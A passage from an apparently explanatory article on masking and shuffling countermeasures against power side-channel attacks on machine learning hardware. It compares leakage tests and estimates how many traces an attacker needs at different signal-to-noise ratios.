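The tests of the two masked designs are far larger than those of BLACKJACK. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) adds a check for attackers who analyse the frequencies in a trace instead of its timing. Shuffling changes only the timing of operations, so this analysis could cancel its effect. With masking, 2 million traces showed no significant leakage in the frequencies either.

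These results come from leakage tests, though, and *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) warns that such tests can't measure a device's vulnerability as an attack's success rate can. The usual t-test also examines one moment at a time, whereas an attacker can combine measurements of both shares, which together determine the secret. Ganesan and colleagues point out that masking with any number of shares remains open to attacks that analyse all of them together.

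The number of traces an attacker needs grows in proportion to 1/SNR without masking and 1/SNR² with two-share masking, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio.

| SNR of a single trace | Traces without masking | Traces with two shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,800 | About 280,000 |
| 0.0001 | 280,000 | About 2.8 billion |

Masking thus multiplies the number of traces needed by about 100 on a quiet microcontroller and about 10,000 on a noisy parallel chip. Collecting 2.8 billion traces from the parallel chip at 23 per second would take almost four years. The microcontroller yields 1,000 traces per second, so an attacker could collect the 280,000 needed in less than five minutes, and masking with two shares would not be enough to protect it on its own.
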